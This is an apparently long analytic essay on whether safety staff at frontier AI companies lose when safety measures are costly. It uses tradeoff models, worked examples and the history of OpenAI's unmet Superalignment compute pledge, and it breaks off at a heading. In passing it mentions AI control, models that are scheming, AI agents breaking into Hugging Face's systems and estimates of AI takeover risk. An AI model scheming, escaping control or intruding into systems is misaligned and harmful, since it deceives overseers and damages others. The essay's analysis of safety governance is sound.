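# Do safety researchers inside AI companies lose whenever safety is expensive?

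## What exactly is being claimed, and what would count against it?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also employ people to keep those models safe. Some critics hold that these people get their way only when safety demands little of the company. On this view, a company will refuse, shelve or weaken any safety measure that would significantly slow it down, reduce its revenue or use up its compute (the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, used to train, study and run AI models). This could be true even if the researchers and their managers are sincere and a good deal of useful safety work gets done. The critics' best-known example is a resource pledge, meaning a public promise of compute, staff or money for safety work. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling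 AI systems more capable than people, 20% of the compute it had secured by then, and by the critics' account never delivered it.

### Who decides

Here, an insider is a researcher or engineer employed by an AI company to work on safety, without final say over products or budgets. Insiders test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to make models do what people intend, build systems that monitor models in use, and write up the evidence that other people use to make decisions.

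OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether to release models that could cause harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. Staff compile one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards. Both go to a Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model, accepts any remaining risk and finds the resources for the safeguards. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, and one of its committees can demand reports.

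eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of these rules in August 2026. The group's standing does not seem to have risen since. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted in November, says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, under the board committee's oversight.

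The law settles some of these choices. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It distinguished those duties from internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Insiders who want measures the law doesn't require have to persuade the company's leaders. They can bring evidence, remind leaders of old promises, go to the board or threaten to quit. Their success depends on their political capital, the standing that lets a person win contested decisions inside an organisation. An override is a decision by leadership against a measure or objection that safety staff put forward. Adoption means that the company puts a measure into practice, not just that it publishes research on it or announces it.

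### What makes a measure costly

A safety measure is "expensive" if it takes a noticeable amount of compute or time from the company's other aims, or noticeably reduces its revenue or competitive position. These effects need to be assessed separately, because the same measure can have a trivial effect on one and a large effect on another.

Compute is the easiest to quantify. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead. That is probably a lot, but it is a share of the work being monitored, not of everything the company runs. The natural metric is the share of total compute that a safety measure uses, together with what the chips would otherwise have done. The essay *Ten people on the inside* imagines a handful of worried employees at a careless company with 3% of its compute,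 and treats this as a small budget. At a frontier developer, 3% would be a huge amount of hardware. Whether the company would miss it depends on whether it has spare chips that month or is rationing them between launches.

Time means, first of all, the number of days by which a release or a training run is delayed. Anthropic put off the start of pretraining (the long initial stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Outsiders cannot check the length of that delay, because, as Tech Trenches' hostile blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date. Staff time also counts. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is shifting well over 100 people towards security, alignment and monitoring, after earlier moves out of the teams that train and run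 its models. Extra work for colleagues counts too. *Ten people on the inside* predicts that colleagues will get a measure rolled back if it makes their own work harder, however little compute it needs.

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post by the same author for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI systems, describes a way to measure compute and labour on one scale. It compares how fast a developer advances towards its goals with a safety measure in place to how fast it would advance if it ignored the risk that its own AI systems cause harm. If the first speed is 80% of the second, the measure slows the developer by 20%. This differs from a 20% monitoring overhead and could be much larger, since it applies to everything the company does.

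Lost revenue is the income a company gives up by holding a model back, turning customers away or removing a feature, compared with what it expected to earn in the same period. Outsiders seldom see that forecast, though they sometimes get a hint from documents for investors. Tech Trenches quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue.

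That warning already involves a loss of competitive position, which is the hardest of these losses to measure because it depends on what rivals are doing in secret. A rough measure is months of lead over the nearest rival. A six-week delay uses up most of a two-month lead but only a small part of a one-year lead. To account for this kind of loss, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI does so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that the company has also asked for safety thresholds that all leading developers would share, so that cautious ones do not end up worse off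 commercially.

### A strict version and a graded one

The claim that insiders lose exactly when safety is expensive implies both that expensive measures fail and that cheap ones succeed. Most of the argument is about the expensive measures, but even a long list of refused expensive requests doesn't show what happens to cheap ones. If companies turned down cheap requests just as often, cost would not explain the refusals, and the right conclusion would be that insiders are weak in general.

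The strict version of the claim is that insiders win when a measure costs little and lose whenever it costs a lot. The weaker, graded version is that the chance of adoption falls as cost rises. Below, *c* is the cost of a measure as a share of what the company can spare, and *p(c)* is the probability that the company adopts a measure of that cost when insiders ask for it.

- Strict version: there is some cost *c\** at which a measure starts to be costly. Below it *p(c)* = 1, and from there on *p(c)* = 0.
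- Graded version: among measures that are otherwise alike, *p(c)* never rises as *c* rises, and it is clearly lower at the expensive end than at the cheap end.

The strict version is the extreme case of the graded one, in which the whole fall happens at a single point. Evidence can therefore refute the strict version without refuting the graded one, but any evidence that refutes the graded version also refutes the strict one.

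The strict and graded versions differ over the size of a company's "safety budget", Redwood Research's term for the total setback to its other aims that a company will accept for safety. Under the strict version, the budget is close to zero, and the company accepts only setbacks too small to notice. Under the graded version, the budget may be substantial, but a measure that would use up most of it is unlikely to be adopted.

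The graded version is a claim about the effect of cost when measures are "otherwise alike". Redwood Research's author argues that when outsiders, or staff with other priorities, are pushing a company, the cost of a measure is an important predictor of whether the company gives in, but perhaps not the main one. It may matter more that the request is easy to understand, that some constituency happens to like it, or that people can verify compliance. A costly measure with all of these advantages could well succeed where a cheap one with none fails. That would be an exception to the strict version, but it would not seriously weaken the graded one, because the two measures differ in more than cost.

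The possible outcomes of a safety request fit in a small table.

| | Company adopts it | Company refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Costly measure** | Refutes the strict version | Fits the strict version |
| **Cheap measure** | Fits the strict version | Refutes the strict version |

To test the graded version, one has to compare adoption rates across the rows, because no single cell can refute it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that insiders at a company make 40 cheap requests and 20 costly ones, and that the company adopts 30 of the cheap ones (75%) and 5 of the costly ones (25%). The ten rejected cheap requests and the five adopted costly ones all contradict the strict version, but the difference in rates fits the graded version. If the company had instead adopted 15 of the costly requests, both rates would be 75%. That would count against the graded version too, unless the costly requests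 also had much stronger arguments behind them.

Taken literally, "whenever" means every time, so one well-documented exception would refute the strict version. A critic might reply that "whenever" was shorthand for "nearly always". That is a reasonable reading, but it is a strong form of the graded version. A single case can't settle it either way, so testing it requires knowing how often safety researchers lose when safety is expensive.

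Nobody outside the companies has good data on how often they refuse safety requests. Companies don't usually publish the requests they turned down, and people tend not to make requests they expect to be refused. OpenAI's rules tell its Safety Advisory Group to strive for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is sensible advice, but it also means that some expensive proposals will be dropped before they reach the person who could refuse them. The refused column is therefore probably too short, especially in the costly row, and a raw count of known requests would make the companies look more receptive than they are.

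### Two ways to get the test wrong

It is tempting to call a measure cheap because a company adopted it. Take the monitoring that costs OpenAI about 20% in compute overhead. A critic can answer that OpenAI must have had the compute to spare, or that monitoring protects the product anyway, so the measure was not really costly. Either might be true. But if adoption itself is the proof of cheapness, nothing can ever land in the cell for costly measures that a company adopts, and the strict version becomes true by definition. It then tells us nothing about AI companies. (A defender of the companies can make the same mistake from the other side, by deciding that any measure a company refused must have been unreasonably expensive.)

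Side benefits make this harder to avoid than it looks. Nearly every safety measure benefits a company in some way, such as through fewer accidents, better press or a friendlier regulator. If one subtracts these benefits from the cost, every measure that a company freely adopts will look cheap, since its leaders presumably thought it worth having. It is better to use the gross cost that people could foresee before the decision and note the benefits separately.

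A share price after a delay is announced is poor evidence of what the company's leaders thought they were giving up when they made the decision. Tech Trenches concludes that the market did not see Anthropic's six-week training delay as a cost, because the company's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Even as evidence of what investors thought, the rise is weak. Tech Trenches concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, and it also mentions that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, so investors were not hearing of it for the first time.

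There is also no agreed threshold for when safety counts as expensive, and it would be a mistake to classify borderline cases after learning how they turned out. The assessment can rely mostly on clear cases. An extra test that runs overnight is not expensive, while a six-week delay to a major training run is expensive in a close race. A safety measure that takes three percent of compute could be classified either way, so the conclusion should depend little on it.

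The other mistake is to credit insiders with what their leaders wanted anyway, an obvious risk with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his company had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit", and called for slower progress in AI capabilities. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalled working on AI's risks as early as 2016, long before Anthropic existed. He has the final say, so he is not an insider in the sense used here, but he argues much as one would. If a company with such a chief executive delays a training run, that shows that a frontier developer can adopt a costly measure, but not whether safety staff changed his mind or he already wanted the delay.

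Companies may also adopt safeguards in response to events. OpenAI dates its stricter safeguards from July 2026, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Insiders may have asked for those safeguards for years and got them only after the break-in, or the break-in may have been enough without any pressure from insiders. Crediting insiders requires some evidence that leadership would have chosen differently without them, such as a plan that changed after a staff report or a recorded disagreement in which executives gave way.

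Leaders sometimes refuse an expensive measure because they think it would not work, and would have refused it whatever it cost. The table lists such a case as a costly measure that was rejected, which seems to support the critics even though cost did not decide the outcome. For each refusal, it is therefore useful to ask whether the company would have said yes had the measure been free.

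## Why would cost decide which safety measures a company adopts?

A company would seldom have a reason to refuse a safety measure that used up nothing. Most measures use up something its leaders want for other purposes, and they will give up only a limited amount of it. In June 2026, Redwood Research published a simple model of this idea by Buck Shlegeris, who wrote *Ten people on the inside*. The model shows when cost should and should not decide what a company adopts.

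### The safety-usefulness tradeoff

In the model, "safety" is how much a measure reduces the risks the insider worries about, and "usefulness" is what the company gets out of its AI, by its own standards. In Redwood Research's version, the company uses its safety budget for the measures that provide the most safety for each unit of usefulness lost. An insider can therefore either invent techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness or increase the safety budget. A small budget covers measures like monitoring, while a very large one might mean not training or releasing an AI model whose risks the company cannot reduce.

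Shlegeris describes two kinds of developer that might behave like this. The first, a "rushed reasonable developer", has the same values and beliefs as the insider but is under pressure it can't escape. It may have a competitor one year behind and believe that letting that competitor catch up would be disastrous. Such a company has to weigh "action risk", the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe, against "inaction risk", the chance that someone else causes one because the company held back. If a delay would cut action risk by two percentage points but raise inaction risk by three, even someone who cared only about preventing catastrophe should refuse the delay.

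This complicates the critics' case, because outsiders can't easily distinguish a refusal of this kind from one made for profit. Any company in a race could also describe itself in this flattering way. One way to tell the difference is to see whether the company's leaders change course when the race or the evidence changes. Under the model, a reasonable developer with a bigger lead spends more on safety, since extra speed is worth less to it. Shlegeris expects this effect to be fairly weak, because advances spread to rivals through products, new hires and hacking. The developer should also accept more delay if it learns that its models are more likely to be scheming, which means pretending to share their developers' aims while pursuing others.

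A developer with "limited political will" cares much less about the risks than insiders do, so insiders need some way to influence it. The simplest is to threaten to quit. In the most efficient bargain, the company agrees to changes up to some total cost, and the insiders choose the changes they think will improve safety the most within that limit. Insiders are fairly well placed to make such a deal, since they work at the company and can see whether it keeps its side.

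### A worked example

Suppose insiders want four safety measures. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity, gains and costs add up. We can think of a unit of cost as a 1% slowdown in the company's work.

| Measure | Safety gain | Cost | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an extra automated test | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| B: monitoring of AI use inside the company | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| C: a longer round of testing before release | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
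| D: holding back a model for months | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |

With a safety budget of 10, the company adopts A and B, which together cost 5 and gain 50. It can't add C, because that would bring the cost to 15. With a budget of 15, it adopts A, B and C and gains 75. With a budget of 45, it adopts all four and gains 125.

At a budget of 15, the company rejects D even though it would do more for safety than any other single measure. The company has no rule against costly measures, and the same leaders would accept D with a larger budget. A budget of 35 would be enough, rather than the full 45. The best choice would then be A, B and D, which together gain 100, so the company would adopt the most expensive measure and refuse C, which costs a third as much. That is compatible with the graded version of the critics' claim, because D does twice as much good as C.

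Cheap measures can also use up the budget. Suppose that insiders at the company with a budget of 15 think of ten more small measures, each with a cost of 1 and a gain of 3. All ten offer more safety per unit of cost than C does. The best package is now A, B and the ten small measures, which together cost 15 and gain 80. The company drops C, although C's cost and gain are the same as before. An outsider would see twelve cheap measures adopted and two costly ones refused, as the strict version predicts. A list of wins and losses at one moment therefore can't show whether the company has a small budget or would refuse to pay for costly measures whatever its budget. Looking at what the company does after something has plausibly changed the budget, such as an accident or a rival's slowdown, is more informative.

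It also matters whether the budget is fixed. A fixed budget fits a bargain in which leaders concede a set amount and no more. A reasonable developer would be more likely to have an exchange rate, and to accept any measure that gives, say, at least two units of safety for each unit of usefulness lost. It would then adopt A, B, C and all ten small measures, giving up 25 units of usefulness in total, and refuse only D. Under an exchange rate, measures that sacrifice little usefulness do not push out those that sacrifice more unless they make them less necessary. Insiders who win many small requests should worry about using up their budget only if it is fixed.

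Some researchers already design their techniques with cost in mind. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on shaping a model's behaviour through the text it learns from, says that developers are more likely to use a safety technique if it is simple to implement and does little damage to a model's abilities. The paper recommends its own method partly on these grounds, since it adds synthetic text to an existing training mix and requires no new algorithms. This is an assumption rather than evidence of how companies behave. But if many researchers share it, companies will receive few proposals that are hard to implement or that weaken their models.

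### What sets the budget

The beliefs of a company's leaders influence how much it will spend on safety. If they share an insider's values but think the danger is smaller, good evidence should persuade them to spend more, and they may be grateful for it. But Shlegeris expects the evidence to be confusing enough that companies can partly discredit it. Leaders can also believe in a danger and still carry on. The Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter, *AISN #81*, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said that developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone, and that they continue either because they have not "internalized" the risk or because they are "locked in a race" with people they trust less. The first explanation is close to Shlegeris's limited political will, and the second to his rushed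 reasonable developer.

When leaders do accept costs, it can be hard to tell how much their beliefs contributed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the choices Amodei cited in the company's defence were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Staff can raise the safety budget because they are difficult to replace. Brookings, a think tank, attributes AI researchers' power to supply and demand. It gives the example of OpenAI, where staff threatened to leave en masse after the board fired the chief executive, and got him back. This shows how much a united workforce can achieve, though the staff were not using their power to obtain a safety measure. Rob Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their own employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder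 to keep and recruit people.

It would be wrong to assume that safety staff have all of this power themselves.

 

An AI company would probably find it harder to lose the people who train its models than its safety researchers. Most safety researchers also lack the influence of someone like Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who helped lead its Superalignment team. Wiblin reports that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers at once. The company was willing to do without them, but it's unclear whether their safety work had anything to do with the firings, because OpenAI later spoke of a breach of trust without saying exactly what it was.

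This source of pressure may also be temporary. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers expect to lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work of improving models. The publication Obsolete argues that AI researchers are automating away their own bargaining power before anyone else's. If so, a safety budget that depends on researchers' threats to quit will shrink as models become more capable, which is when insiders would most want it to grow.

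How much a company loses by making a sacrifice for safety depends partly on its competitors. Fortune (2026) links competitive pressure to Anthropic's decision to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a new model unilaterally just because it doesn't yet know how to make it safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said he worries about losing control of AI, but the Center for AI Safety quotes him as saying that OpenAI pursues recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. On that view, OpenAI would lose its position if it gave up the work, and very few companies would accept that loss for the sake of safety.

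According to a standard argument, competition rules out expensive safety in general, because a company that pays for it loses business to one that does not. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, replies that this argument usually depends on the company paying the extra cost on everything its AI does. The company could instead use expensive, specialised agents only for tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which are less than 1% of the total. Suppose such an agent costs ten times as much to run as an ordinary one, and all tasks are the same size. Using it for every task multiplies the bill by ten, but using it for 1% of tasks adds only 9%. This works only if the company can tell in advance which tasks are dangerous.

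However, safety techniques that sacrifice less performance may not make AI safer. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, a 2022 tool for exploring risky competition, covers the case where everyone learns how to make many AI systems safe with little loss of performance. A company in a close race could respond by going faster at the same level of risk. In terms of Shlegeris's model, the better techniques would have reduced the safety budget.

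Competition can also increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to other firms. Unsafe behaviour costs those firms money, so they will pay more for a safer model, and the provider invests in safety to charge higher fees. Competition among the customers generally raises that investment. This theoretical result covers only the safety that customers will pay for. A bank has a reason to pay for a model that leaks less data, but much less reason to pay to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

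Investors also have mixed interests. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warns in its share filing that a serious safety incident, even one involving another company's AI, could damage its business. So shareholders have a financial reason to want some safety spending. But Anthropic can't prevent a rival's accident by spending more on its own models, and it would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe of its own. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

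Investors may have less formal control than this suggests. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a special class of share lets the founders largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay. He also thinks the filing understates the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. He reports that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand and compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. It therefore needs a great deal of future revenue or new funding, and investors can influence it by withholding that funding, whatever their voting rights.

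### Why a popular measure can beat a cheap one

The people pushing a company for safety often don't know which measures work, or they want something else. Shlegeris thinks pressure from governments, the public and poorly informed staff could matter more than direct bargaining with well-informed insiders. A company under such pressure will look for the least costly way to satisfy whoever is complaining, which may be very different from the least costly way to reduce the risk.

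Suppose that journalists and politicians have heard of D, the most expensive of the four measures, because anyone can understand holding back a model and can see whether the company has released it. Nobody outside the company has heard of A, the cheapest. The company might then adopt D and ignore A, spending 30 for a gain of 50, when A, B and C together would have gained 75 for half the cost. It might also find a cheap gesture that satisfies its critics but does nothing for safety.

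Outside assessors have to justify their conclusions to an audience, so they concentrate on what they can explain, and the company then improves those things. Legislators have to choose measures in advance, partly based on what an inspector could check, and companies can lobby to change the wording. A legal limit on the total risk a company may impose would avoid much of this trouble, since the company could meet the limit in the cheapest way. Shlegeris doubts that governments will adopt such a limit in a useful form. He expects companies to run a risk of AI takeover of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, and thinks a government that believed this would do something much more drastic than set a limit. If a company's official assessment falls below a legal threshold, he expects to conclude that the assessment is wrong.

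For an insider, this means that a request takes effort to get the company to agree, on top of the cost of the measure itself. Shlegeris also favours measures that still work when a company has little interest in making them work. This is one of his reasons for studying AI control, which aims to stop a model from doing serious damage even if it tries to. Outsiders can test such safeguards more reliably than they can test whether a model has the right aims.

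### Ten people with little political capital

In January 2025, when Shlegeris published *Ten people on the inside*, he had a much narrower idea of what insiders could achieve. The essay contrasts a careless company with a much more cautious ideal, a developer that aims for less than a 1% chance of its AI escaping in the first year of use. The careless company's leaders occasionally talk about AI risk but don't take the danger of misaligned models very seriously. Ten of its employees do, and they can build what they like within their own team as long as leaving them alone is easier for the company than firing them.

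Shlegeris thought that ten such people could still reduce the risk substantially. They could gather evidence of danger, install safeguards and try to produce a model trustworthy enough to take over some of the work. He wanted them to choose techniques whose complicated parts their own team could handle, so that other staff had little to do. Researchers outside the company could help by developing methods that were ready for the ten to use.

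Readers of the essay questioned whether even this was realistic. One wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anybody's work harder, because large companies run complicated systems and even getting information means bothering other people. He allowed that checking records of AI use afterward might be manageable. He thought ten people in a company of a thousand researchers might get 0.3% of its compute, well below the 3% Shlegeris had imagined. Another reader worried that the company might learn to avoid hiring people with these concerns, or move its most sensitive work into a small group the ten couldn't reach.

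If colleagues can veto any inconvenience, and almost every useful measure causes some, then the ten will lose many requests that need little compute. In that case, the strict version of the critics' claim would be wrong because it is too optimistic about insiders.

By June 2026, Shlegeris was less keen on this plan and more interested in pressing companies to make bigger sacrifices. He still thought it reasonably likely that a few people implementing cheap techniques would be an important source of risk reduction. He left a full explanation of the change for later, but he worried that practising the company's point of view had made him think too much about what people can do with weak influence. A reader of the June post argued that as models get better at hacking, they may defeat many of the cheap safeguards. In the worked example, A and B would then reduce risk less for the same cost, so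 a small budget would achieve less and less. Pressing for bigger sacrifices makes sense only if the budget can grow, and none of this is evidence that companies will agree to that.

### What each model predicts

A company with a single fixed budget has a cost cutoff at any given moment. But budgets differ between companies and change over time, and some costly measures do much more good than others. Under the tradeoff model, adoption across many decisions should therefore fall gradually as cost rises. It would instead drop sharply at a low cost if nearly every budget were tiny.

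| Model | Link between cost and adoption | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people with little political capital | Sharp threshold at a very low cost | Costly requests fail almost every time, and so do cheap ones that inconvenience colleagues |
| Rushed reasonable developer | Gradual decline | Some costly measures succeed, especially after new evidence of danger or when the company's lead grows |
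| Limited political will, with informed insiders bargaining | Gradual decline | Adoption rises and falls with the insiders' bargaining power, and small wins can use up the budget |
| Pressure from outsiders or poorly informed staff | Weak link | Costly measures succeed when they are popular and easy to check, while obscure cheap ones fail |

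## What happened to the computing power OpenAI promised its Superalignment team?

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI tried to settle part of its safety budget in advance. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised a fixed amount of compute to one research problem, getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI gave the work to a new team for four years, led by Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

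The Superalignment team's plan needed a lot of computing power. The team wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, make sure people could trust it, and then run huge numbers of copies to work out how to align smarter systems. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said the team wanted to "turn compute into alignment". It could use compute for AI systems that help people check other systems' work, or for automatic searches through a model's internal workings. Eventually it would use most of the compute to run the automated researcher.

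### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI stated the promise twice in its announcement, and the two versions differ. Near the top, OpenAI said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which reads as a promise to the team. Further down, it spread the same 20% "over the next four years" and assigned it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". There it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many other teams to contribute, so the 20% could include compute used by those teams.

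Leike explained in interviews soon afterwards that "secured to date" meant all the compute OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered. OpenAI had therefore promised 20% of a fixed amount, not 20% of whatever it acquired later. Filan asked whether the company would keep to roughly 20% as it got more. Leike replied that it depended on how things went, and that the team might turn out to need much less. He also told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, one team might develop a method, and another that was better at large-scale work might then use most of the compute.

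Some of the coverage left out these qualifications. The Center for AI Safety described a team "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Even Wiblin introduced his interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources.

Taken at face value, OpenAI's pledge was clearly expensive. Leike told Filan that he wanted a number large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, and that 20% was plausibly more than all other investments in alignment combined. If the figure had been much larger, he said, people could have questioned whether OpenAI could realistically provide it while still training frontier models. A commentary in Lawfare later called the pledge "not a trivial commitment" for a company whose main expense is computing power.

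### From July 2023 to May 2024

The fullest account of what the team received is Kahn's (2024) *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, which Fortune published days after the team disbanded. Kahn relied on half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. They said that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute, and that the team got far less than 20% through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

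Between budget meetings, OpenAI's researchers could request extra computing capacity, which the company called "flex" compute, for new projects. Leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's flex requests, according to the same people. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The leaders who overrode these requests also had to supply computing power for the rest of the company's research.

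In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a less powerful AI model supervised a more powerful one. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

By then the team had lost its most powerful member. Sutskever sat on the board that fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, on November 17. He voted for the firing and told Altman about it. After the staff rebelled, he wrote that he deeply regretted his part in it, and left the board when Altman returned. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever never came back to work, and that after Thanksgiving he had no access to the team's research and no role in directing it. They thought nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about its compute.

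On Tuesday, May 14, 2024, Leike posted that he had resigned (Fortune, 2024), in the same week that OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. That Friday he explained that he disagreed with the leadership's "core priorities" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" (CNN, 2024). "Sometimes we were struggling for compute," he wrote, adding that the research was getting harder and harder to do. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running record of the two departures, also records that he wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including on security, monitoring and alignment, and that he was concerned it was not on course to get these problems right. The shortage of compute was therefore one part of a broader disagreement.

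OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people by Kahn's count. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the research on risks from more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024), which cited Wired. Engadget's *The OpenAI team tasked with protecting humanity is no more* reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help meet its safety goals. In Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said this change began "weeks ago". If that is right, OpenAI had begun to break up the team before its leaders announced their departures, and Leike's resignation may have been partly a response.

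### How good is the evidence?

Kahn's sources all agreed that the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Leike supports them on the record, but he gave no figures and said only that the team was "sometimes" struggling for compute, which is a milder complaint than having requests routinely refused. TechCrunch, in a report that OODA Loop partly reprinted, cited a team member who said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. That person may also have spoken to Kahn, so they are not necessarily a seventh source.

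People who fall out with an employer may exaggerate, but these people also had reasons to stay silent. They told Kahn they feared for their jobs, their shares in the company or both. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to him, so his article doesn't include an explanation from the people who refused the requests. It also doesn't give the size of any request, which is a serious gap because refusing 0.1% of the company's chips would mean something quite different from refusing 10%.

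A figure for the team's total share came almost two years later, in April 2026, when the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Tech Brew summarised their finding as about 1–2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware. This fits what Kahn's sources said, but the amount the team got depends on what the percentage is a share of. If it is a share of the July 2023 stock, the team got between a twentieth and a tenth of the promised 20%. If it is a share of what OpenAI had by the spring of 2024, the team got somewhat more, because the company had presumably added chips in the meantime. The age of the hardware lowers either estimate, since an old chip does less work than a new one. In both cases, the team got far less than a fifth of the original stock.

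### Twenty percent of what, and by when?

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024, because the company never published a schedule. One of Kahn's sources said there were no clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or perhaps 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

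OpenAI's phrase "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" is ambiguous because an amount of computing depends on both the number of chips and how long they run. It could mean a fifth of the chips for one year or for four years, and the second would be four times as much computing.

To compare the three readings, we can call the July 2023 stock 100 units and suppose that OpenAI's fleet of chips triples every year. The growth rate is an illustration, not an estimate of OpenAI's actual growth. If the company gives the work *s* units in year *n*, it gives *s* / 3^(*n*−1) percent of its fleet. The back-loaded schedule in the table has an assumed 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth, the same four-year total as 5 units a year.

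| Year | Fleet, in units | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| All four | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

On the most generous reading, OpenAI would have given up a fifth of its chips in the first year but less than 1% by the fourth. The share would have fallen more slowly if the fleet had grown more slowly. If the fleet had only doubled each year, 20 units would still have been 2.5% of it in year four. The back-loaded schedule sounds like the same promise, but it never takes more than 1% of the fleet, so it would hardly have been an expensive measure.

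The table probably understates the burden at the start, because some of the July 2023 stock was still on order. If only half of that stock had arrived, 20 units would have been 40% of the chips OpenAI could use. Leaders who were short of chips in 2023 thus had a strong reason to delay keeping the promise, since the promised chips would be a smaller share of the fleet as it grew. Even the largest total in the table, 80 units, would have taken only about 3% of the fleet if OpenAI had delivered all of it in the fourth year.

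If the 1–2% that the New Yorker reported was a share of the July 2023 stock, it comes to 1–2 units. That is less than the 5 units a year of the middle reading, but about what Kahn's source imagined for the early years of a back-loaded one. If it was instead a share of the fleet in May 2024, which at a rate of tripling yearly had grown about two and a half times, it comes to 2.5–5 units. At the top of that range, the team could have received about what the middle reading required in its first year. Under either assumption, it could not have received 20 units.

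OpenAI could have back-loaded the schedule in good faith, because the team would have needed most of its compute late even if the company's leaders had been very generous. Leike told Filan that he hoped to know within two years which techniques to use, and to have the automated researcher mostly finished within three. OpenAI had tried GPT-4, its best model at the time, on alignment research and found it not very useful. Leike also admitted to Wiblin that none of the existing methods was ready to run at scale.

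But a team has to run experiments to find out which methods are worth a lot of compute, and the flex requests were presumably for such experiments. By refusing them, OpenAI made it less likely that the team would ever find a method worth scaling up. It then disbanded the team in the first of the four years, so nobody can find out whether most of the compute would have arrived in the fourth. At that stage, outsiders would have had little way to tell whether OpenAI still intended to keep its promise or had quietly dropped it.

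### OpenAI's answer to the senators

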